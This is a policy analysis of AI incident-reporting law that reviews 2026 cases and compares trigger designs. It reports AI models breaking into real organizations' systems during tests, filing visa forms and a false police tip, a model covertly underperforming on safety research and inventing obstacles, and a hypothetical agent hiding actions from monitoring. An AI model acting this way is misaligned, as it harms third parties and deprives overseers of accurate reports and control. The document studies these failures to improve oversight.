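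Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its own review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day the company had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. All three involved tests by Irregular, a firm that builds and runs cybersecurity evaluations for several developers. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

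The review had missed one batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic came across the batch in August while compiling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was to investigate the incidents independently. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model during one of its tests, before Anthropic had reported them.

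Google's incidents happened in May, also during tests by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed them on September 18, when the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Irregular said it had notified the developers concerned in late July. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the company had contacted the affected organizations and that the model had stopped in each case. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had stayed silent because it regarded the episode as "mistaken identity" rather than an example of misalignment.

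In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, including the visa applications it had discovered in late September. Hoefer notes that the State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. In another incident, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The police objected to what they described as a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

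OpenAI was meanwhile publishing a series of smaller cases. The total had reached nineteen by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, a Fortune report from that month. Most dated from May or June, so the public typically learned of them three to five months later.

### Slow discovery and slow disclosure

Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, the first visa application for more than four, and the earliest of the three July cases for about three. Of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, up to 54 passed before the security team documented the breach. The state reporting deadlines would not have shortened that part of the delay, because they start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns the facts.

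Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had written to Anthropic in August, drew on the timing to argue in a second letter, dated September 2, that nothing in the company's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the July incidents. Anthropic calls its review "proactive". Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic found the incidents before the victims did but, as it readily acknowledges, went looking because of OpenAI's news. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later conceded much of Casar's point. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but for the rest it had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

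A search that starts after another developer's scandal is weak evidence of earlier avoidance. In the invented example from the calculation of search costs, a $1m search isn't worth doing at a 1% chance of a finding, even when no law requires a report, but it is at 10%. OpenAI's announcement must have raised every other developer's estimate of that chance, and it probably also raised the chance of exposure, because more organizations would now be checking their systems for AI agents. So a company that had never thought about reporting duties would have started searching on the same day as one that had avoided looking for months.

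The ease of Anthropic's search is more troubling. It took about a day to find all three incidents, so the effort required can hardly explain why nobody had done it in May. Most likely, the company believed its test environments were sealed and saw no reason to check. That would be neglect rather than a decision to stay ignorant. But Casar complains in his letter that Anthropic had not answered whether anyone at the company or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and an answer would help to show which it was.

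Neglect also fits OpenAI's missed warnings better than avoidance does. Its staff had monitoring in place, looked at what it flagged, and misjudged the warnings or failed to pass them on. The case is still a concern for anyone drafting a discovery trigger, because the company could have "discovered" the problem in late May, on June 27 or on July 19, depending on whose knowledge counts.

Discovery was slow even with public attention. The visa test produced nineteen more applications in August, after the July disclosures, but Anthropic did not discover them until late September. On August 31 the company reported that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents, which may be how it eventually found the applications. Even so, at least three weeks passed between the last application and the discovery.

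The gap between discovery and disclosure says more about willingness, because by then the developer has the facts. It varied a great deal:

- OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20 and announced it the next day.
- Anthropic took three days to contact the organizations in its first three cases and six to tell the public.
- It told the State Department about the visa applications between one and three weeks after discovering them.
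- OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Services Australia.
- Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, and then spoke because a newspaper had the story.

If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and had started on August 12, it would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the email. OpenAI's explanation, that it wanted to complete its investigation first, is believable, and companies in every industry give it. A company can also always give this explanation, since it can always investigate a little longer. Using a public tip inbox to report a breach of a government system is harder to defend, although the email did offer a briefing and supporting evidence.

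Google's case is the closest the year came to relabeling. No law clearly required Google to report, so it was applying its own standard. Both Google's and Anthropic's models had gained access to real organizations during tests by the same firm, Irregular, which confirmed that the same security issues lay behind both companies' incidents. Anthropic also argued in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it published them anyway, and a month later it named two alignment problems as well. Google treated a similar judgment as a reason not to disclose. Gemini did stop each time, whereas one of Anthropic's older models continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. This makes Gemini's behavior less worrying, but it doesn't justify leaving the public to learn about it from a newspaper.

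### Candor without a clear duty

The evidence that developers did not avoid looking is stronger than these delays suggest, because developers found most of the incidents themselves. In the table above, Hugging Face is the only victim that detected the incident before the developer did. Services Australia had not noticed the breach of its portal, and the State Department had the visa forms but did not know that a model had sent them. These cases might well have gone undetected for years if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet about them.

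They also had no clear legal duty to report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the state laws required a report of the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta think that no incident of this kind had clearly met the state definition by the end of November. OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which has since opened an investigation, but it is unclear whether EU law required that report either.

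Besides announcing the incidents, both companies took steps that a developer trying to stay ignorant would not have taken. OpenAI brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the models' behavior. METR and Redwood published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI also locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, halted its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and urged other developers to search their own records.

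Some of this candor was less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and Hugging Face's staff were reconstructing what had happened. OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent and hoping they never traced the agents to it. The victims in Anthropic's July cases might eventually have checked their logs, and Irregular, which had other clients, would have had to know. Anthropic also filed for a stock market listing in October, and a company about to sell shares has reason to announce bad news itself before a journalist reports it. With exposure that likely, the companies may have disclosed because being found out would have hurt them more.

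That explanation works less well for a finding that has no victim. In November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which describes how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed the model giving up on solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. Researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and some as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no difference. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

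Outsiders could not easily have discovered the cheating in February or the flawed environments, and Anthropic acted on both before OpenAI's announcement in July gave everyone a reason to look. Anthropic also admits in the post that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that some flawed environments had slipped past its checks. This is good evidence that a developer will look for misbehavior that nobody else would have found. But a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to look. It published this account only after the July incidents, when it needed to show how much safety work it had been doing.

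On August 21, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Under the proposal, described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the law would cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The monitoring requirement addresses the central problem with a discovery trigger, because a developer with a duty to monitor can no longer avoid reporting by not looking.

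OpenAI's proposal defines the incidents to monitor for narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face breach but probably not the visa applications or the false police tip, since neither involved breaking into anything. It would also not cover a model that deceived only its own developer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a less generous reading of OpenAI's motives from an executive, Darren Kimura, who argued that a large company can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. Both motives may be real, and the amendment would be equally useful to California in either case.

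When OpenAI published the request, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least nine days, and nobody in the Australian government received an email about it for another twenty days. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, though a company can sincerely want a duty to monitor and still be slow to tell a particular victim.

Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and Anthropic's experience supports this warning. After its July disclosure, Casar demanded its logs, a full timeline and the number of times in the past year that an internally used model had acted outside its authorized environment. These are reasonable requests from a legislator, but they add to the burden of reporting. Until September 18, Google had not disclosed its own incidents and had no such announcement to answer for. The October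 disclosures brought Anthropic more trouble, and Curi and colleagues report that they prompted the White House to instruct all developers to disclose incidents immediately.

### Incidents missing from the published cases

The number of incidents that a developer publishes depends on three quantities:

published incidents = incidents that happened × share found × share of those published

Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year. The first finds half of them and publishes 90% of what it finds, so the public hears of 18. The second finds a tenth and publishes half of those, so the public hears of two. A third developer has only two incidents, and finds and publishes both. Outsiders can't tell the second developer from the third, and the first looks worst. Likewise, OpenAI's nineteen cases could mean that its models misbehave more than others, that it searches harder, or that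 it is more willing to publish, and the count alone doesn't favor any of these explanations.

The published cases give a few hints about what share of incidents developers find. Anthropic's first review found three of at least four incidents of the same kind. It missed the fourth because a batch of records was incomplete, not because the case was subtle. Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that its three July incidents were the only ones, and his September letter lists this among the questions the company had not fully answered. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a few days later. Victims were worse than developers at detecting incidents, so outside detection is a weak check on how many the developers missed.

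Critics therefore object mainly to relying on companies to disclose problems themselves. Fischer and Presta observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has also criticized this reliance. The companies can fairly reply that they disclosed a great deal when nobody could have forced them to. That answers a charge of concealment, but it doesn't show how much misbehavior they never looked for, because the companies themselves don't know.

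*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) goes further, arguing that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. The theory of testing and disclosure makes this plausible, but the events of 2026 cannot confirm or refute it because the law had not yet taken effect. California's reporting duty was in force all year, but most of what happened probably fell outside its definition of a critical safety incident. Developers had no reason to expect that discovering incidents outside that definition would oblige them to report, so their failure to search earlier is poor evidence that the duty deterred them.

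Their later openness is an equally poor guide to how they will behave under a duty that does apply. A company that volunteers a finding chooses the date, the wording and the amount of detail, and it may earn some credit for honesty. Under a duty to report, it has less control over the timing, gets less credit, and may have to defend its account to an official who can seek a fine. On the other hand, state reports are confidential, which might make a developer more willing to send one than to publish a blog post, and a company that is already searching for its own reasons may not stop because it must also report what it finds.

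Evidence on whether developers avoid looking could start to accumulate after January 1, 2027, when the New York and Illinois duties begin. A comparison would need to measure searching separately from reporting, for example by the share of internal agent runs each developer reviews and how soon it reviews them. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs covers a single emergency review. Developers don't have to include such figures in California's short incident report, and a developer that finds nothing doesn't have to file a report.

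## Choosing between the developer's discovery and events outsiders can see

A legislature must choose what triggers a reporting duty before it knows how developers will respond. Suppose that in January a coding agent starts hiding some of its actions from its developer's monitoring software, and nobody notices. In September the agent, now used by a hospital, alters a medication record and conceals the change, and a patient gets the wrong drug. A duty triggered by the developer's discovery of misbehavior could have produced a report in January if someone had read the right log, while a duty triggered by harm would not produce one until at least September.

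The harm trigger is easier to verify. An attorney general can learn of the injury from the hospital, and the date is on the patient's chart. To prove that the developer had discovered the deception in January, she would need its logs and some evidence of who had read them. The state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*), so the logs may be gone. Even after an injury, though, the hospital knows that the record was wrong, but perhaps only the developer knows that an AI agent changed it.

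The discovery trigger produces reports up to eight months earlier, which is the main reason to use it. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only mass damage and deaths, the government learns little beyond what it would have heard anyway.

As in the earlier worked example, the harm trigger gives the developer more incentive to search. A developer that finds the deception in February can fix the agent and avoid both the injury and the report. This advantage shrinks if the developer doubts that it would fix what it found, because a record that it knew of a danger and neglected it would look terrible in court. The advantage can also reverse after an injury, because a developer that investigates whether its model was involved may establish the link that obliges it to report.

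Each trigger also leaves some misbehavior permanently unreported. A harm trigger leaves out near misses, deception that hurt nobody, and injuries that no one connects to a model, while a discovery trigger leaves out anything the developer didn't find.

### The crash-reporting order and the Cruise case

A harm trigger operates earlier if it covers smaller harms. The state AI laws start at bodily injury, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sets a much lower threshold. Since 2021 it has ordered named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving, or assisting a driver, at any point from 30 seconds before impact onward. For self-driving vehicles, the current order covers crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, and some with less.

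A low threshold lets the agency notice a pattern before anyone is badly hurt. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, a self-driving car company, after 16 reported crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* mentions one injury, which was minor. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could change lanes without yielding.

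A company can try to hide even a harm as visible as a crash on a public street. Cruise, the self-driving car subsidiary of General Motors, did so after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's detection system didn't register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

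The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference without mentioning the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its written report, which had to cover what happened before, during and after the crash but omitted the dragging. Employees gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but Cruise didn't correct the omission then or in a further report ten days after the crash.

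Several penalties followed:

- California took away Cruise's license to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Fortune (2024) reported. These measures responded to the danger of the cars as well as to the reporting.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that the company had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter.
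- In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

Cruise maintained in the civil case that it conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. That it handed over the full video seems inconsistent with a plan to conceal what the video showed. But the company later accepted responsibility for the criminal charge, which requires intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

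Cruise could not hide the crash and reported it within a day, but it left out what the car did next. NHTSA depended heavily on the company's own video and data for evidence of that. A harm trigger can therefore produce a report that does not honestly describe the AI system's conduct. It does give investigators an outside event to check the report against. Prosecutors could compare Cruise's account with a known crash at a known time, but there might be no evidence outside the company to contradict a false report about deception on an internal server.

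The order is still in force. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028, three years after it was issued, and NHTSA was still relying on it in a 2026 paperwork filing. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes, whereas Cruise had one day, and they report lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The administration was also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

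The most useful part of the order for an AI law is its definition of "notice", which starts the deadline. A company has notice when it receives information from any source and in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. The information can consist of unverified allegations, so the company can't postpone its first report by continuing to investigate.

The definition doesn't remove the advantage of knowing less. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. The first group may report more crashes simply because it has better data. A manufacturer must update its report if new information arrives, but it has no duty to gather more. A manufacturer whose cars lack data links will have fewer crashes to report,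 much as a developer that doesn't read its logs will have fewer incidents to report. NHTSA doesn't suggest that any manufacturer has left out data links to avoid reporting.

### Severe injuries that employers don't report

Workplace injuries provide a larger test of whether companies report visible harm. Since 2015, American employers have had to tell the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or its state counterpart within 24 hours when a work injury puts an employee in hospital. Coworkers, doctors, insurers and the injured person all know about such an injury.

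Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, checked how often Michigan employers complied by comparing their reports with a separate list from the state's 134 hospitals. They identified 2,887 workers whom employers should have reported from 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them (43.6%), and the rate hardly improved over the three years.

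Even that figure probably makes employers' compliance look better than it was. The hospital list missed 649 of the workers whom employers reported, so some injured workers were presumably on neither list. Of the 2,238 workers on the hospital list, employers had reported only 611, or 27%. If being on one list made a worker no more or less likely to be on the other, 27% would be the better estimate of compliance, though any failure to match names across the lists would make it too low. A fair reading is that employers left more than half of these injuries unreported, and perhaps close to three-quarters.

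Other evidence also suggests that employers underreport severe injuries. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018) cites a Massachusetts analysis in which employers had reported 38 of 120 serious amputations. It also cites a former head of OSHA, who estimated that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported. He said this was because many small and mid-sized employers didn't know the rule and others thought they would face little consequence for not reporting. They had some reason to think so, since the auditors examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported between 2 and 47 days after the event and concluded that OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of those cases but had not.

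Frontier developers are unlikely to fail to report this often. There are few of them, they employ lawyers who know the law, and an agency can watch each one. In Michigan, companies with at least 250 employees complied significantly more often than the average. The Michigan study is more relevant for its method. Reilly and colleagues could find the gap because they had a second list of injuries. No hospital or insurer keeps a list of injuries to which an AI model contributed, so a state would struggle to measure how many its developers had failed to report.

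Reporting can be much more complete when several parties report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff account for 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7%. The number of reporters cannot explain the whole gap in reporting between wildlife collisions and worker injuries, which differ in many other ways, but having several reporters is a sensible practice to copy.

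### Triggers that need neither harm nor a candid developer

A law can also start the reporting duty at an event that happens before serious harm and is visible to someone other than the developer. Four such triggers are worth considering, and a legislature can adopt more than one.

**Unauthorized access.** The duty could arise when a model gets into another organization's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. Such an intrusion is the nearest equivalent of a minor car crash. The duty would cover the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and the intrusions by Claude and Gemini during tests. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their state's reporting threshold.

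The trigger also doesn't depend on what caused the access. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the year's testing failures to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting their testers. A developer that agreed would still have to report the access. Like the definition in OpenAI's proposal to California, the trigger doesn't cover deception inside the developer's own systems, and it probably doesn't cover the visa applications or the false police tip.

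A developer could avoid having to report an intrusion by arguing that a poorly protected server was open to everyone, or by never tracing the intrusion to its own agent. The victim may detect the intrusion without knowing who is responsible, which is one reason GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.

The drafter must also decide when the time limit for reporting starts. Starting it at the access can put a developer in breach before it could have known about the access, but starting it at the developer's discovery again rewards leaving the logs unread. Starting it at discovery or at notice from outside, whichever comes first, removes part of that reward.

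**Notice from a victim.** Under this trigger, an outsider's message to the developer starts the deadline, as it does under the crash order. The message has a date, and the sender keeps a copy, so an official can prove when the duty arose without seeing the developer's files. The trigger covers harm and intrusions that a victim has noticed and can connect to a model, even if the developer disputes the victim's account.

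A reporting duty triggered by events outsiders can see misses the incidents they can't see. Those made up most of the recorded incidents in 2026, since developers usually knew before their victims did. This trigger can supplement the developer's own discovery but would be a poor replacement for it.

A developer could avoid notices by making them hard to send. It might publish no address for them, leave the inbox unread, or demand proof that only its own logs contain. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring a public contact address and treating a message as received on the day it arrives there. They can also let victims write to the state directly, as California does. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, has proposed a broader system that combines mandatory company reports, voluntary reports, and an accessible channel for the public.

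A company with hundreds of millions of users will receive many mistaken complaints. To deal with this problem, the crash order uses the test of whether the alleged facts, if true, would meet the definition. An AI law could use the same test and accept a very short first report. Where a full report would get in the way of containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and the details later.

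The reporting duty could start with a finding by an outside tester. Evaluators such as METR, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute sometimes see misbehavior that has no victim. Under this trigger, the state could learn that a model deceives its developer before the deception hurts anyone, and a second party could confirm what happened and when. The trigger would also have shortened Google's silence, because a 15-day deadline running from Irregular's notice would have expired in August, more than a month before the newspaper story.

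A tester trigger misses whatever testers don't see. They usually study a model for a limited time and with limited access, and they rarely watch a developer's own staff use it. The state definition of deception also excludes deceptive behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a tester who set out to provoke deception and succeeded might have found no reportable incident. A tester trigger therefore needs its own definition of deception.

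A developer could avoid this duty by inviting no testers. It could also choose a lenient firm, restrict what the firm may examine, or bind it to secrecy. Developers would then have an incentive to limit outside investigation instead of their own. A duty triggered by testers' findings is therefore strong only if the law also requires testing, or at least bars developers from using contracts to stop testers from reporting.

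A law can require developers to report on fixed dates, such as every quarter, whatever they have found. Each report would describe what the developer searched, how thoroughly, and what it found, if anything. A finding would then add a few lines to a report that is due anyway, although officials may still ask questions about it. A developer that didn't search would have to say so, which would let officials distinguish it from one that searched and found nothing. Arnold and Llerena also cite METR's argument that periodic reports save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a model's release.

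Reporting on fixed dates suits near misses and small faults that matter only when there are many of them. It is too slow for an emergency, and the reports can't include what nobody has found. The easiest way for a company to evade the requirement is to search little and report the result vaguely. Poor drafting can make this worse. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the word "any" leaves open what a company owes if it has made no assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to skip assessments, or make them less rigorous, when its reporting duty depends on them and the law sets no minimum standard.

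Companies may also fail to file. Many American workplaces must submit an annual summary of injuries, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that employers submitted one for only 159,000 of the 451,000 establishments covered in 2016, or 35%. Missed filings should be easier to prevent among frontier developers, because there are few enough for a state agency to list them all and call any that missed the deadline. GAO had to estimate even how many workplaces owed a summary.

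NHTSA used to require a monthly report even from companies with nothing new to report, so a company hiding a crash had to miss a deadline or file a false statement. The agency dropped this requirement in 2025 to reduce the burden, and now it can't tell whether a company that files nothing has had no crashes or is ignoring the order. Requiring quarterly statements from a few large AI developers would add little work, and a developer hiding misbehavior would likewise have to miss a deadline or lie.

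### Matching the trigger to the misbehavior

No single trigger covers everything legislators want reported. The developer's discovery has to remain one of the triggers, because in some cases only the developer will ever have the facts. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when a model is stolen or control over it is lost, even if nobody is hurt, and the table follows their proposal. Where the table lists two triggers together, the deadline should start at whichever comes first.

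| Misbehavior | Main trigger | Second source of reports | What still goes unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model contributes to an injury or serious damage | the harm, with the deadline starting at notice from anyone, verified or not | the developer's discovery | injuries that nobody connects to a model |
| A model gets into another organization's system | unauthorized access, with the deadline starting at discovery or the victim's notice | an outside tester's finding | intrusions that nobody detects or traces |
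| A model misuses a channel open to everyone, such as a public form | the developer's discovery or the recipient's notice | fixed-date reports | messages that everyone takes for a person's |
| A model copies itself to an outside computer or escapes control, and nobody is hurt | the developer's discovery or notice from whoever runs the computer | an outside tester's finding | copies that nobody finds |
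| A model deceives its developer's monitoring, and nobody is hurt | the developer's discovery or an outside tester's finding | fixed-date reports that describe the search | deception that nobody looks for |
| A model often cheats or cuts corners in small ways | fixed-date reports | an outside tester's finding | faults that the developer doesn't count |

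## Requiring developers to look and checking that they do

The law can extend a reporting duty to deception that nobody has looked for, either by treating the developer as knowing what a proper search would have found or by requiring the developer to search. Both approaches depend on someone outside the company checking what the developer did, and in 2026 outsiders mostly saw what developers chose to show them.

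### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge is the narrowest standard. The regulator has to prove that somebody at the company knew the facts, usually from messages, tickets or testimony. California's SB 53 comes close to this standard, because its deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which the statute doesn't define. A court could read the word more broadly, but a developer would have a good argument that it can't discover something it never looked at. It is also unclear whose discovery counts, for example when an engineer reads an alert without realizing what it describes. New York and Illinois still require that somebody learned the facts, even if that person didn't realize what they described.

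The doctrine of willful blindness treats people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they knew it. The standard American test comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision. SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer there, copied everything but its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents. Pentalpha didn't tell the lawyer about the copying, and the lawyer didn't find SEB's patent.

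The court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge when the defendant both believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had done both. Carelessness does not meet this test, nor does recklessness, which means ignoring a known risk that is substantial and unjustified.

The test is poorly suited to the searches that a reporting duty is most likely to deter. In the worked example, a $1m search had a 10% chance of finding reportable misbehavior. A manager who turns it down thinks there is probably nothing to find, so the first condition isn't met, whatever the manager's motive. The test would catch a manager who hears from an engineer that an agent has almost certainly been switching off its monitoring and then orders the team not to open the logs. Even then, the regulator would have to prove what the manager believed, and a careful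 manager wouldn't have written that down. Drafters should also write the doctrine into the law, because the court was interpreting a patent law that requires knowledge, and SB 53's reporting section uses a different word.

Under a constructive knowledge standard, a regulator doesn't have to prove what anyone at a company believed. A company that sells consumer products in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. The commission's rules treat the company as knowing whatever it would have known if it had taken due care to check complaints, including what a reasonably prompt investigation would have found. The rules normally allow ten working days for that investigation. The commission has to prove that a warning reached the company, that a reasonable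 company would have followed it up, and that the follow-up would have revealed something reportable.

Under such a rule, OpenAI's June 27 alert, which staff didn't pursue far enough, would have mattered much more. The time allowed for reporting might have begun soon afterwards, if the law made unauthorized communication between agents reportable.

The consumer rule applies only after a complaint or some other warning, and unread logs don't lead to complaints. Federal privacy rules for health records go further by treating a breach of patient data as discovered on the first day that an organization knows of it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. California could define "discovering" the same way by adding one sentence.

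| Standard | What the regulator must prove | Result if a manager turns down a scan of old logs that contain a reportable case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | somebody at the company was aware of the facts | no breach |
| Reasonable belief (New York, Illinois) | the company had learned facts that support a reasonable belief | no breach, because nobody learned the facts |
| Willful blindness | the manager thought a case highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | breach only with proof of both |
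| Constructive knowledge after a warning | a warning arrived, and reasonable follow-up would have revealed the case | breach only if there was a warning |
| Constructive knowledge from general diligence | a reasonable developer would have scanned the logs and found the case | breach |

The last standard changes the earlier calculation. Suppose a developer that never searched faces the same $80m penalty and the same chance of exposure as one that concealed a finding. With a 30% chance of exposure, not searching now costs 0.1 × 0.3 × $80m = $2.4m on average, because there was something to find one time in ten. Searching and reporting is still worth −$0.5m, but that is $1.9m better than not searching. With a 5% chance of exposure, searching is better by $0.5m, the same as when there was no duty to report.

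This probably overstates the effect. Undiscovered misbehavior is harder to expose than a finding in a developer's files, since no employee can leak it. In the 30% case, searching would be worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of undiscovered misbehavior being exposed were above 6.25%.

Hindsight is the bigger difficulty, because once an investigator knows which of a million transcripts matters, any search that missed it looks careless. Frontier developers also have few settled practices to cite in their defense. A company that fears this will report every doubtful alert to the state. The standard is fairer and easier to apply if the law sets out beforehand roughly how much searching is enough.

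### Section 8(e) and the DuPont case

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to report risks they discover, but it has long required very little testing. Under Section 8(e), companies that make, process or distribute a chemical must inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. But the act didn't require them to test a chemical before selling it. EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure to it was substantial, and danger is hard to show without tests. Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests in 2016.

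DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists for years in the body and the environment, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. EPA alleged that the company had the following information and didn't report it:

- In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus.
- By the mid-1980s it had detected PFOA in public water supplies near the plant.
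- By 1991 it knew that the level in the water was higher than its own guideline for exposure in the community.

EPA learned of this in 2001 from a lawyer who represented local residents in a suit against DuPont. DuPont hadn't reported it under an amnesty that EPA offered in the early 1990s for late section 8(e) reports. EPA filed its complaint in 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case under any environmental law. DuPont earned about $2 billion that year, so the settlement equaled about three days' profit.

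This was concealment of findings. DuPont did look, and it went on looking for years after section 8(e) took effect, presumably because it cared about its workers' health or about lawsuits. The case is therefore no evidence that a reporting duty deters testing. If anything it is mild evidence the other way, at least for a company that has its own reasons to test and little fear of exposure. The worked example predicts the same at a 5% chance of exposure, where the developer searches and keeps quiet. (The developer in the example also fixes what it finds.)

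We can't tell from the DuPont case how many chemical companies decided not to test, because lawyers can't obtain results from tests that nobody ran. But the case does show that a reporting duty triggered only by discovery is weak by itself. EPA had no list of tests that DuPont should have run, so it had no reason to notice that results were missing, and they came out twenty years late through a private lawsuit. If DuPont had also had a duty to test, EPA would have known which results to ask for.

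### Setting a minimum amount of testing

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, because developers could otherwise choose assessments that are unlikely to turn up anything they must report. Suppose a law requires a company to report whatever it finds in its assessments but leaves the assessments to the company. The company could put 200 standard questions to a model for $20,000, or it could spend $1m reading a month of internal transcripts. Both count as assessments, but only the transcripts are likely to reveal deception. Careful work can only add to what the company must report, while a company that chooses the questions can truthfully report that it found nothing.

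They see a related problem in the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether an event was deception, or whether it points to a greater risk of catastrophe. Reports are meant to produce that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

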